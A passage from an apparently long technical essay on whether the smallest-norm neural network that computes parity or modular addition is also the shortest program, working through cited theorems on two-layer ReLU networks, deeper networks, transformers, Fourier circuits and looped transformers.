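With enough examples of modular addition, implementing the rule takes smaller weights than storing a lookup table, so the same network has a short description and a small norm. Parity has an equally short rule, but in two-layer ReLU networks the lookup table has the smaller norm even with far more examples than are needed to determine the rule, and the most compact network that computes parity does not have the smallest weights.

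### One direction

Parity takes d inputs, each 1 or −1, and outputs their product, which is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. The program prod(x) computes it for any d and is seven characters, or 56 bits, long.

Ardeshir and colleagues asked how large the R-norm of a two-layer ReLU network must be to fit parity on all 2ᵈ inputs. Their inputs have length √d. Scaling them to length 1 would multiply every R-norm by √d and leave the networks' ranking unchanged.

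The compact solution adds up the inputs, which gives one of the d + 1 numbers −d, −d + 2, …, d. Flipping one input from −1 to 1 raises the sum by 2 and reverses the parity, so the labels alternate along this list. A zigzag function of the sum that passes through these d + 1 points therefore computes parity. It has d − 1 bends, and a network needs about one neuron per bend. The zigzag is a ridge function, meaning it depends on the input only through one weighted sum of the coordinates.

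The R-norm of a ridge function is the total size of its slope changes, with slope measured per unit of distance along the chosen direction. Neighbouring sums lie 2/√d apart and their labels differ by 2, so the slope alternates between √d and −√d. Each of the d − 1 bends changes the slope by 2√d, so the total is 2(d − 1)√d, or 1,980 for 100 inputs.

Other directions do not help much. Every input must have a non-zero weight in the sum, because flipping an input with zero weight would reverse the label without changing the output. If we start with the input whose signs are all opposite to those of the weights and flip one coordinate at a time until they all agree, each flip raises the weighted sum and reverses the label. The function must therefore rise or fall by 2 in each of d steps, which together cover a distance of at most 2√d. The absolute slopes of these steps add up to at least d^1.5,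 and because the slope reverses each time, so do the changes in slope. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that the order d^1.5 holds even for ridge functions that only come within ½ of each label.

### Many directions

Most of the zigzag's bends are at sums that rarely occur. With 100 inputs, about 96 percent of all input combinations have a sum between −20 and 20, but the bends run from −98 to 98.

Ardeshir and colleagues avoid this waste with a function that handles only the middle. For even d, it is a bump that equals 1 where the sum is 0, falls to 0 at −2 and 2, and stays at 0 beyond. It has three bends and an R-norm of 2√d. Inputs with a sum of 0 all have d/2 entries of −1, so they have the same parity. The bump with the right sign is therefore correct on all of them, and it outputs 0 on every other input.

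The same bump works after flipping the signs of any fixed set of coordinates, which gives 2ᵈ possible directions. Every input lies in the middle for the same fraction q of these directions, so averaging all the bumps gives q times the parity, and dividing by q gives the parity. The R-norm of the result is at most 2√d/q, which is about 2.5d because q is about 0.8/√d.

| Inputs d | Bends, one direction | R-norm, one direction | Bends, all directions | R-norm, all directions |
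|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 24 | 10.7 |
| 10 | 9 | 57 | 1,536 | 26 |
| 100 | 99 | 1,980 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 251 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 63,200 | 2 × 10³⁰¹ | 2,507 |

For d ≥ 8, the average has a norm below d^1.5, so no ridge function can have the smallest norm. The zigzag has far fewer nonzero weights (L0) and takes far fewer bits to write out. The two networks differ less clearly in the length of their shortest programs, because a short loop over all sign patterns can generate the weights of the average.

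A network can get most of the saving with far fewer neurons if it only has to approximate the labels. Ardeshir and colleagues draw directions at random and put a short zigzag with about t bends along each one. For a fixed error and t between about √d and d, the network has on the order of d²/t neurons and an R-norm on the order of t√d. Lowering t from d to √d therefore reduces the norm from about d^1.5 to about d, but increases the number of neurons from about d to about d^1.5. Random directions have no short description, so when t is about √d, listing them takes on the order of d² bits.

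Ardeshir and colleagues find the same effect for a cosine wave along the diagonal of the cube, with a period ρ between 4/√d and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, an average over many directions approximates the wave with an R-norm of order √d/ρ, while ridge functions need at least order √d/ρ². The gap therefore grows as the period shrinks, and parity has the shortest period, ρ = 4/√d.

### Why no network does better than order d

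As with random labels, a network needs a large total weight if, for every neuron of size 1, the average of the neuron's output times the label is small.

A single neuron agrees only weakly with parity. Among four inputs that differ only in two chosen positions, two have even parity and two have odd parity. If the neuron's bend does not fall among the four, the neuron is linear on them and their contributions to the agreement cancel exactly. For a neuron whose input weights are all 1/√d, the bend falls among the four for a fraction of inputs of order 1/√d, and what remains after cancelling is also of order 1/√d. The average agreement is therefore of order 1/d. Ardeshir and colleagues prove a bound of this order for every neuron and conclude that, for d ≥ 8, any exact fit has an R-norm of at least d/8.

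Majority, which outputs 1 if most inputs are 1 and −1 otherwise, needs much smaller weights than parity, although its program, sum(x)>0, is one character longer (leaving aside how it writes the output). For an odd number d of inputs, a ramp between the sums −1 and 1 computes majority with two bends and an R-norm of 2√d. With 10,001 inputs, majority therefore needs an R-norm of at most about 200, while parity needs at least 1,250. The difference arises because flipping one input always changes the parity but changes the majority only when the vote is nearly tied.

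### Learning parity from random examples

Suppose a network is trained on only n random inputs labeled with their parities, and training returns a fit with the smallest R-norm. Ardeshir and colleagues proved that if n is far below d²/√(log d), then with probability at least ½, every such fit has a root-mean-square error on new inputs close to 1, the error of a network that always outputs 0.

The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on the R-norm. If n is below a constant times d², then with probability at least ½ some network stores the n answers with an R-norm of at most 4n√(ln d)/d. A network whose error is 1 − α needs an R-norm of at least αd/8. The smallest-norm fit cannot have a larger R-norm than the network that stores the answers, so α has to be tiny.

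For example, suppose there are 10,000 inputs and 20,000 examples, and that the proof's unspecified constant covers this case. A network can store the answers with a norm of at most 24, but it needs a norm of at least 1,250 to compute parity. The smallest-norm fit then has an error of at least 0.98.

The same examples contain more than enough information to find the rule. Suppose the learner knows only that the label is the product of some subset of the inputs. There are 2^10,000 subsets, and each wrong one matches the label of a random example with probability ½. After 10,010 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is below one in 1,000, and solving linear equations modulo 2 quickly finds the right subset. A learner that picks the shortest program that fits the examples also does well. Since prod(x) takes 56 bits, the standard bound for short descriptions implies, with 95 percent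 confidence, an error rate of at most about 0.2 percent after 20,000 examples.

The theorem is about squared error, so it does not exclude a smallest-norm fit whose small outputs have the right sign more often than not. For example, a network that outputs 0.02 times the parity has the right sign on every input, even though each output is off by 0.98.

With enough data, the smallest-norm fit does learn parity. Ardeshir and colleagues proved that on the order of d³/ε² examples are enough for a mean squared error of ε, when outputs are clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The d³ comes from a standard estimate that the error is roughly the R-norm times the length of the inputs, divided by √n. With a norm of order d and inputs of length √d, this gives d^1.5/√n. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by a factor of about d√(log d), and the true threshold between them is unknown. Ardeshir and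 colleagues expect that the gap could narrow with a better answer to a question Bubeck and colleagues left open about how gentle the slopes of a two-layer network can be if it fits n examples.

### Parity with more layers

The order-d cost belongs to parity and the two-layer ReLU network together. Other architectures make the same function cheap or expensive in different ways.

A deeper ReLU network can multiply its inputs in pairs. If a and b are each 1 or −1, their product is |a + b| − 1, which takes two ReLU neurons. Each later layer multiplies the previous layer's results in pairs until one product remains. For 128 inputs, this takes seven hidden layers and 254 neurons, and every weight is 1 or −1. The table compares this network with the two earlier solutions. It leaves out biases and gives each neuron in the two-layer networks input and output weights of equal size.

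| Network for 128 inputs | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Sum of squared weights | Path norm, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1 | 128 | 5,700 | 32,500 |
| All directions | 1 | 5 × 10³⁸ | 640 | 3,600 |
| Tree of pairs | 7 | 254 | 762 | 16,384 |

The tree has only slightly more neurons than the one-direction network, but its sum of squared weights is almost as small as that of the network with 10³⁸ neurons. Depth therefore removes most of the conflict between having few neurons and having small squared weights. It does not remove the conflict for the path norm, because the number of paths through the tree quadruples with each layer.

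The sums of squares at different depths are only roughly comparable. Doubling every label doubles the smallest sum of squares in a network with two layers of weights but raises it by only about 19 percent in one with eight. The tree's architecture may also allow smaller weights.

For some functions, even unlimited width does not make up for a missing layer. The pyramid ReLU(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) needs five neurons in two hidden layers, with squared weights that sum to 9. Nakhleh and Nowak point out, citing Ongie and colleagues, that functions of this kind have an infinite norm in networks with one hidden layer. Such networks can approximate the pyramid to any accuracy, but their total weight grows without limit as the error shrinks.

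The type of gate matters as well as the depth. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) cites a 1986 result by Håstad that circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates with few layers need exponentially many gates to approximate the parity of d bits. One hidden layer of about d ReLU neurons computes it exactly.

### An activation that suits parity

Morwani and colleagues calculated the largest possible margin for a two-layer network that must output the parity of k of its n inputs. Each neuron raises a weighted sum of the inputs to the power k, an activation that makes parity easy, and multiplies the result by two output weights, one for each answer.

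Expanding the k-th power gives many products of inputs. When we multiply each product by the parity and average over all inputs, only the product that contains each of the k relevant inputs exactly once survives. Its coefficient is k! times the product of the k relevant weights. The best neuron of norm 1 therefore gives these weights the same size a and sets the weights on all other inputs to zero. Its pair of output weights also has size a. Since (k + 1)a² = 1, the neuron's average margin is

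k! · √(2(k + 1)^−(k+1))

A single neuron reaches this margin only on average. With k = 2, for example, the neuron (x₁ + x₂)² outputs 4 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, so it gives no margin when they differ. Subtracting a second neuron, (x₁ − x₂)², changes the outputs to 4 when the inputs agree and −4 when they differ. For general k, using one neuron for each of the 2^(k−1) sign patterns gives every input the same margin. Morwani and colleagues prove that the formula is the maximum margin for networks with at least that many neurons. As in the ReLU construction, the solution averages over many directions.

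The network's output is homogeneous of degree k + 1 in its weights, so the norm needed for a margin of 1 is the formula's value raised to the power −1/(k + 1). This norm falls as parity involves more inputs, from about 1.22 for k = 2 to 0.98 for k = 6 and 0.81 for k = 10, while the R-norm of the ReLU network grows in proportion to k.

Much of the fall is due to the theorem's norm, which matches the neurons' degree and so adds no penalty for using more neurons. If all 2^(k−1) neurons have the same size, the ordinary sum of squares at a margin of 1 rises from 1.9 for k = 2 to 11.5 for k = 6 and 109 for k = 10. The number of neurons rises from 2 to 32 to 512, while the program prod(x) does not change. Longer parities are therefore simpler by the theorem's norm, more complex by the ordinary sum of squares, and equally complex by program length.

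Morwani and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the matching penalty on ten inputs, four of them relevant. Its margin approached the predicted maximum, and its largest neurons had the predicted weights.

### The iterated tent map

The tent function from the section on weight decay gives a second short program with a large norm. The calculation for ten applications works the same way for k, and a two-layer network that computes the resulting zigzag has a norm of at least

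(2ᵏ − 1) · 2^(k+1)

A network with k hidden layers of two neurons each has squared weights that add up to 40k − 18.

| Applications k | Two-layer norm, at least | Squared weights, k hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,984 | 182 |
| 10 | 2.1 million | 382 |
| 20 | 2.2 trillion | 782 |

The three measures grow at very different rates. One more application of the tent roughly quadruples the two-layer norm and adds 40 to the deep network's sum of squares. Only k changes in the program, so the program's length grows with the number of digits in k. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the short deep implementation to its reuse of the same small module.

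Telgarsky proved that shallow networks cannot avoid this by approximating the zigzag with fewer neurons. His argument counts how often a function crosses the height ½. Adding neurons to a layer adds crossings, while stacking layers multiplies them, so a shallow network of moderate size has few. It therefore stays on one side of ½ over intervals where the zigzag keeps changing sides, and is wrong about half the time there. One case of his general theorem gives a one-input network with 16,008 layers, 24,012 neurons and only five distinct weights and biases. No ReLU network with at most 20 layers and about a million neurons comes within an average distance of 1/64 of the function it computes.

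The same count applies to a two-layer network with the smallest norm, fitted to random examples of the zigzag. Savarese and colleagues proved that connecting the examples with straight lines is always one of the smallest-norm fits. With k = 10 and 100 examples, this fit crosses ½ at most about 100 times, while the zigzag crosses it 1,024 times. By Telgarsky's bound, the fit is on the wrong side of ½ throughout at least 40 percent of the intervals between the zigzag's crossings. This happens even when the examples have no noise, because the fit can reach the smallest norm without bending between them.

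Nakhleh and Nowak attribute the deep network's small sum of squares to repeated scaling and illustrate this with a lower tent. They multiply the tent by a factor a of at most ½, which makes its slopes no steeper than 1. Applying this lower tent k times gives a(2a)^(k−1) times the original tent, which has a single peak and no oscillations. With a = 0.4 and k = 10, the peak is only about 0.05 high. Producing the oscillations therefore requires doubling the slope in every layer as well as repeating the tent.

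Their limit on how much depth can reduce the norm of a one-input function also constrains functions of several inputs. If a ReLU network of any depth has a norm of 1 by their measure, then along any straight line through the centre of the unit ball its slope changes by at most 2 in total. High-frequency functions therefore have a large norm at every depth. They also cite a proof that the sum of squares can follow the same pattern as the number of neurons. If a function needs exponentially many neurons with two layers but only moderately many with three, its sum of squares is also exponentially large with two layers but only moderate with three.

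### Parity in transformers

The results on two-layer networks do not carry over directly to transformers, which have attention and normalisation layers. Hahn and Rofin (2024) review earlier proofs in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*. In 2020 Hahn showed that, under two formal models of attention, no transformer computes parity at every input length. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak found that layer normalisation breaks one of Hahn's assumptions, and they constructed a transformer that does compute parity. In practice, they could not find this solution by training.

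Hahn and Rofin connect the difficulty to average sensitivity, which is the number of single flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. For inputs of length n, it is n for parity, of order √n for majority, and 1 for a function that returns the first input. They prove that

C · (average of B²) ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n

where s is the average sensitivity and H is the number of attention heads per layer. C depends on the sizes of the weight matrices, and B measures how strongly the normalisation layers can magnify small differences. For parity, the right-hand side grows roughly like √(n/log n). Either the weights or the magnification must therefore grow with the length of the input. For majority and for the first input, the right-hand side does not grow.

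Despite the bound, the weight norm is not a good measure of parity's complexity in transformers. Scaling down the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the function unchanged, because the layer's magnification increases by the same factor. A transformer can therefore compute parity with small weights in those places. This is how normalisation makes Chiang and Cholak's construction possible.

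But a transformer that computes parity on long inputs is fragile. Hahn and Rofin considered a tiny change, in a random direction, to all the parameters except the position encodings. They proved that if the network is wide enough for its depth, then on long enough inputs the mean squared change in the output is at least about 1, however small the perturbation. This is a large change, since the correct outputs are 1 and −1. The fragility also affects the description length of the weights, because rounding them is a perturbation too. Longer inputs probably require more digits per weight, although the program for parity stays the same length.

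This may also explain why gradient descent has trouble finding such solutions, since they are isolated points with steep surroundings. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* describes the loss landscape around a solution, so its theory does not depend on a preference for small weights. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), which reviews later work, reports that lower sensitivity also goes with flatter minima and better robustness for functions whose inputs and outputs can take more than two values.

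The difficulty arises only when a transformer must compute the parity of many inputs in one pass. Transformers learn the parity of a small, fixed number of inputs well, and Hahn and Rofin note that the fragility disappears if the model can write intermediate results to a scratchpad. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every position, learn parity easily and still compute it correctly on inputs longer than the ones they trained on.

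## Which circuit has the largest margin for modular addition, and is it the shortest?

Parity is addition modulo 2. The grokking experiments use modular addition with a larger modulus. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 71, for example, 40 + 50 gives 19. The program is again a short expression, (a+b)%71. Morwani and colleagues worked out exactly which two-layer networks compute modular addition with the largest margin, so we can compare the smallest-norm network with shorter ones.

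### Adding angles

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues took apart small Transformers that had learned modular addition and found that they added angles. Picture a clock face with p marks. The network places a at the angle 2πka/p for some whole number k, called the frequency, does the same with b, and adds the two angles. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The right answer scores 1, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. If p is prime, every other answer scores less. With k = 1, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the two neighbours of the right one. With k = 5 and p = 71, they are the two answers 14 marks away from it, because 5 × 14 = 70 is one mark short of a full turn.

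Networks can compute this score in several ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) reviews earlier work on two of them. "Clock" circuits add the angles inside the attention layer, and "pizza" circuits average the two points on the circle. A single network can contain both kinds.

### The theorem

Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their weighted sum. Each neuron has one weight u(a) for every possible first number, one weight v(b) for every possible second number and one weight w(c) for every possible answer. It adds

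(u(a) + v(b))² · w(c)

to the score of answer c. A neuron therefore has 3p weights, and its homogeneity degree is 3. The theorem uses the L(2,3) norm, the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed sizes, because splitting a neuron into copies leaves this norm unchanged.

The training data are all p² sums, for a prime p above 2. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest margin at norm 1 is

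√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

In every network that reaches this margin, each neuron's u, v and w are cosine waves with the same frequency and amplitude, and the phase shifts of u and v add up to that of w. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. Higher frequencies are redundant because k and p − k give the same waves.

### How the proof works

The gap on the worst example is hard to maximise directly, so the proof works with averages. It assigns each example a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A network's worst gap cannot exceed its weighted average gap, so the largest weighted average among networks of norm 1 is an upper bound on the margin. If a network of norm 1 reaches that bound and has the same gap on every example, its worst gap equals the bound, and no other network of norm 1 can do better. The network also shows that no other weights give a lower bound.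 Because all sums play the same role in the task, Morwani and colleagues guess that equal weights will work.

The gap also depends on the highest wrong score, which no single neuron determines. The proof therefore subtracts the average of the p − 1 wrong scores instead. The new gap is a sum of contributions from the neurons, and it is never smaller than the true gap, so a ceiling on it also applies to the true gap. A neuron of size s contributes s³ times as much as the same neuron scaled to size 1. Since the cubes add up to at most 1, the ceiling is the most that a single neuron of size 1 can contribute.

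To find that neuron, we expand the square into u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b), each multiplied by w(c). The first two terms drop out on average. For a fixed a, for example, the right answer runs through all p values as b varies, so the u(a)² term gives it no average advantage over the wrong answers. Only the product u(a)v(b)w(a + b) is left.

The next step uses the discrete Fourier transform, which writes any list of p numbers as a constant plus waves of different frequencies. When the product is averaged over all a and b, waves with different frequencies cancel. Let Uₖ, Vₖ and Wₖ be the sizes of the Fourier coefficients of u, v and w at frequency k. The neuron's contribution is then

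4/((p − 1)p²) · (sum over k of Uₖ · Vₖ · Wₖ · cos(mismatch in phase))

The phase mismatch is the shift of u plus the shift of v minus the shift of w. Setting it to zero makes the cosine 1 without increasing the norm. For a neuron of size 1, the squares Uₖ² + Vₖ² + Wₖ² add up to at most p/2 over all the frequencies. For a given sum of squares at one frequency, the product is largest when the three sizes are equal, and it then grows as the 3/2 power of that sum. Because this exponent is greater than 1, dividing the squares equally between two frequencies gives only 2 × (½)^1.5, or 71 percent, of what one frequency gives. The best neuron therefore uses a single frequency, with each of the three squares equal to p/6, and its contribution is the margin in the theorem.

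Such a neuron gives a good gap only on average, so the proof still requires a network whose gap is the same everywhere. The cosine of a + b − c expands into four terms, each a product of a sine or cosine of a, one of b and one of c. Two neurons can compute each term, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, so eight neurons produce the full cosine score for one frequency.

If all the frequencies have equal strength, their scores add up to (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one. (The printed proof gives 0 for the wrong answers, but the stated margin matches −½.) Because the wrong answers all tie, their average score equals their maximum, and the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones is the same for every example. The network reaches the upper bound on the margin with 8 neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, or 4(p − 1) neurons in total.

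The certificate also shows that a largest-margin network must use every frequency. Such a network must have the same gap on all examples and give all wrong answers equal scores. Subtracting the wrong answers' score from every output leaves a spike at the right answer. A spike contains every frequency in equal amounts, and each neuron supplies only one.

### The networks for p = 71

For p = 71, the construction has 35 frequencies, 280 neurons and 59,640 weights. A single frequency, which takes 8 neurons and 1,704 weights, is enough to rank the right answer first.

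Suppose a network divides a fixed L(2,3) budget equally among some set of frequencies, with eight neurons for each. Its score for each answer is then proportional to the average of the frequencies' cosines, which is always 1 for the right answer. With one frequency, the average for the best wrong answer is cos(2π/71), or about 0.9961, so the gap is about 0.0039. With all 35, the average for every wrong answer is −1/70, so the gap is 71/70, about 259 times as large. Outputs grow as the cube of the norm, so the one-frequency network needs about 6.4 times the norm to reach the same margin.

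No set of frequencies can give a gap above 71/70 between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's. Each cosine averages −1/70 over the 70 wrong answers, whatever its frequency, so the choice of frequencies can only make the wrong scores more even. A few frequencies already do this well. With 1, 5, 14, 17 and 25, the best wrong answer has an average cosine of 0.34, so the gap is 0.66. This network has 40 neurons and needs only 15 percent more norm than the largest-margin network to reach the same margin.

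Morwani and colleagues also describe a network without this frequency structure. For each of the p² input pairs, it has two neurons that together add 1 to the correct answer's score on that pair and add nothing on other pairs. This is a lookup table, and the same construction works for any function of two numbers. The table below shows all four networks scaled to a margin of 1, with the ratio of input to output weights chosen to minimise the norm.

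| Network for p = 71 | Neurons | Weights | L(2,3) norm | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 8 | 1,704 | 82.5 | 13,600 |
| Five frequencies | 40 | 8,520 | 14.9 | 760 |
| All 35 frequencies | 280 | 59,640 | 12.9 | 1,100 |
| Lookup table | 10,082 | 2.1 million (30,246 non-zero) | 23.6 | 12,000 |

The one-frequency network has the fewest weights and the largest norm. Its norm is larger than the lookup table's by both measures, although it implements the rule and the table stores all 5,041 answers. So whether the rule or the table has the smaller norm depends on how many frequencies the network implementing the rule uses. The table's sum of squares grows by about 2.4 for each stored answer, so a table of fewer than about 460 answers has a smaller sum of squares than the 35-frequency network.

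The last column also ranks five frequencies ahead of all 35. For neurons of degree 3, the ordinary sum of squares grows when the same output is spread over more neurons, as in the copying examples. Going from 40 neurons to 280 at the same output strength multiplies the sum by the cube root of 7, or 1.9, while the wider gap divides it by only 1.3. So the theorem's conclusion that every frequency appears depends on the L(2,3) norm. With ordinary weight decay on the same neurons, the 280-neuron network is not the smallest-norm solution.

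### Is it the shortest?

The largest-margin network is far from the shortest by number of weights, since it has 35 times as many as the one-frequency network. The one-frequency network's small gap reduces this advantage somewhat because it requires more precise weights. If the waves have height 1 and we round their values to steps of 1/128, the errors in the one-frequency scores can exceed the gap. But 16 bits per weight are enough, and the whole network takes about 27,000 bits. The 35-frequency network works with 8 bits per weight and takes about 477,000 bits.

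The gap almost disappears if we measure the shortest program that generates the weights. This program needs one cosine formula and a list of eight sets of phase shifts, however many frequencies the network uses. To cover all 35 frequencies, it also needs the loop "for k in range(1,36)", which has 20 characters, or 160 bits. The loop for the five-frequency network, "for k in(1,5,14,17,25)", is two characters longer, so its program is slightly longer even though the network has a seventh of the weights.

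The result is different again if we describe the function that the network computes. Apart from scale and an added constant, the largest-margin network scores the right answer 1 and every other answer 0. The expression c==(a+b)%71 computes this in 11 characters, while the one-frequency score, cos(2*pi*(a+b-c)/71), takes 20. This difference is too small to favour either side. The lookup table computes the same scores as the largest-margin network, apart from a constant, so we cannot distinguish the two by describing the function, although their L(2,3) norms differ by a factor of 1.8.

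The smallest network also depends on the activation. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that two hidden neurons are enough if each applies a sine to its weighted sum. For example, the input weights can turn each number into an angle, so that the weighted sum is the total angle. One neuron takes the sine of that angle, the other uses a bias to take its cosine, and the output weights compare the results with each possible answer. For p = 71 this takes 284 weights and one bias, since a and b can share their input weights. The score is again a single cosine, so the relative gap is still 0.0039.

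With a bias, the same two neurons add any number of inputs, but Huang and Li prove that a ReLU network of the same design without biases needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add m numbers. For p = 71 and 7,371 numbers, that is 100 neurons. The program sum(x)%71 is the same for any number of inputs. In their experiments with wide networks, larger normalised margins came with better accuracy on new sums.

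### How many frequencies trained networks use

Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 71, using 40,000 steps of gradient descent and a small L(2,3) penalty. The margin approached the theoretical maximum. In each neuron, almost all of the strength of the input weights was at one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over all 35 frequencies. A ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty gave a similar but less exact result, with around 90 percent of each neuron's strength at one frequency and all the frequencies present. The theorem does not cover ReLU, but for ReLU neurons the ordinary penalty is the one that stays the same when a neuron is split into smaller copies with the same total output.

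Single-frequency neurons alone are not evidence that training has maximised the margin, because they emerge early in training when the starting weights are small, as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. Within a neuron, waves of different frequencies then grow almost independently. Each of the three waves at a frequency grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so the frequency with the most favourable random start outgrows the rest. Weight decay sets a threshold, and neurons that grow too slowly shrink towards zero.

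They tested this on networks trained on data with 10 percent random labels. Without weight decay, the network fitted all the training labels and got no new sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it fitted nearly all the labels, including the random ones, and got nearly all new sums right. At 0.0005, it learned the rule and no longer fitted the random labels, and at 0.001, training failed. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) finds that networks of squaring neurons trained from small initial weights learn the frequencies in order of coefficient size, largest first.

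Most other trained networks use far fewer frequencies than the theorem's (p − 1)/2. Nanda's Transformers used between three and eight. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli from 59 to 66 and found that those with a single hidden layer learned all the frequencies when each input number was a list of 0s with a single 1. Networks learned far fewer when they had more hidden layers, or a trained embedding that first turned each number into a list of 128 values. Earlier models with trained embeddings learned about three to seven.

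A few frequencies are enough because a wrong answer scores nearly as high as the right one only if almost all the cosines are close to 1 at the same time. Each additional random frequency makes this coincidence less likely by a constant factor, and there are only p − 1 wrong answers to rule out. McCracken and colleagues estimate that with probability at least ρ, m random frequencies give a gap of more than δm between the sums of cosines if

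m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = ½ and δ = 0.156, the right-hand side is ln p. That gives five frequencies for p = 71 and 14 for a modulus near a million, where the largest-margin network would use about 500,000. The derivation is partly heuristic because it replaces the cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak. In the paper's experiments, though, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, up to moduli of about 4,000 for Transformers and 5,000 for simpler networks. Single-frequency networks were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings.

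McCracken and colleagues write that they do not know why a trained embedding reduces the number of frequencies. Weight decay is one possible reason. With the embedding, a ReLU network has degree 3 instead of 2, and the p = 71 comparison shows that an ordinary penalty can then favour a few frequencies over all of them. The embedding is also a linear layer in front of the ReLUs. Such layers make weight decay favour functions that depend on few directions of the input, and each frequency takes up two directions. Neither argument proves this for these networks, and the training dynamics could produce the same result without any preference for small norms.

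When the modulus is not prime, some frequencies have an additional advantage. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 takes the same value on all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, so it sorts the 66 numbers into six exact groups. The Chinese remainder theorem gives a classical way to do modular arithmetic by combining several such groupings. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks on this modulus and found that all their architectures favoured the frequencies that give exact groups, though the networks also learned frequencies that sort the numbers only approximately.

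### Longer sums and other groups

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers, using neurons that raise their weighted sum to the power k. The largest margin is

2 · k! / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((k−1)/2))

For k = 2, this is the earlier formula. Each neuron again uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears. The construction uses 2^(2k−2) · (p − 1) neurons, although Li and colleagues note that fewer may be enough.

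| Numbers added, modulo 47 | Neurons | Norm matched to the degree | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 10.5 | 630 |
| 3 | 736 | 10.4 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 2,944 | 10.0 | 12,000 |

The last two columns are for a margin of 1, with all neurons the same size. As with longer parities, the theorem's norm falls slightly as the task grows, while the ordinary sum of squares and the number of neurons rise steeply and the program sum(x)%47 stays the same. Li and colleagues trained a network of 2,944 neurons on half of the 4.9 million possible sums of four numbers. Nearly every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 23 frequencies.

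Morwani and colleagues also generalised the result from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. For example, the 120 shuffles of five objects form a group, and the network must output the single shuffle that results from doing two in a row. The theorem uses irreducible representations in place of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to every element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices, and it is irreducible if it does not break down into smaller representations.

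Their theorem covers groups whose irreducible representations can all be written with real numbers, provided they meet a further condition, which holds for shuffles of up to five objects. In every largest-margin network, each neuron uses one irreducible representation, and the network as a whole uses all of them except the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element. For shuffles of five objects, the construction uses 1,190 neurons and needs an L(2,3) norm of about 19.6 for a margin of 1. A lookup table of the earlier kind would need 28,800 neurons and a norm of about 33. A network of 2,000 neurons trained with the matching penalty approached the maximum margin, and each of its neurons came to use one representation.

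Researchers disagree about whether networks trained in the usual way find the same solution for shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues reported in 2023 that the networks multiply representations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later trained networks under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, the groups' equivalent of numbers that share a remainder. For groups that fail the theorem's further condition, the largest-margin network still has neurons that use one representation each, but the network leaves some representations out.

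## How can it be proved that smallest norm means shortest program?

The disagreements so far arose in networks with real-valued weights, mostly ones with only one or two layers of weights. Two recent preprints prove, under different assumptions, that a small norm and a short description go together. Musat restricts the weights to a grid and lets the network run in a loop, and he relates the norm to the length of the shortest program. Jacot keeps real-valued weights but uses very deep networks and a weighted L1 measure, which he relates to the size of the smallest circuit. Musat discloses that AI helped him with the proofs, but the main steps of his argument are short enough to follow by hand.

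### The theorem for looped transformers

A looped transformer repeatedly applies the same block of layers to its own output. It emits its answer one symbol at a time and stops when a designated output becomes positive. In Musat's model, every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step δ, and no weight can exceed a fixed size, much as in the 8-bit formats that many deployed models use.

Take a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K. Among all looped transformers that compute f, let N be the smallest sum of |weight|^p, so that p = 1 gives the L1 norm and p = 2 gives the sum of squares. The theorem states that

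N ≈ δ^p · K / log₂ K

and that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. For K = 1,000,000 bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000. With a step of 1, the best network therefore has a norm of roughly 50,000 in the limit formula, whichever p we use. For K = 2,000,000 bits the figure is about 96,000. The right-hand side keeps growing with K, so among functions with long enough programs, the one with the clearly longer program also needs the clearly larger norm.

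The proof has to show that a network with a small norm can be turned into a short program, and vice versa.

### Turning weights into a program

Suppose a looped transformer has W non-zero weights. We can describe it by listing the source neuron, target neuron and value of each of these weights. A fixed piece of software can then read the list and run the network. Because the network uses fixed precision, the software can reproduce every step of the computation exactly.

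Each weight touches two neurons, so W weights touch at most 2W neurons, and we can delete the rest. For W = 1,000, naming one of 2,000 neurons takes about 11 bits, so naming both ends of a weight takes about 22. The order in which we list the weights doesn't matter, and a code that ignores the 1,000! possible orders saves log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8.5 per weight. Each weight then takes about 13.4 bits for its position, plus a few for its value.

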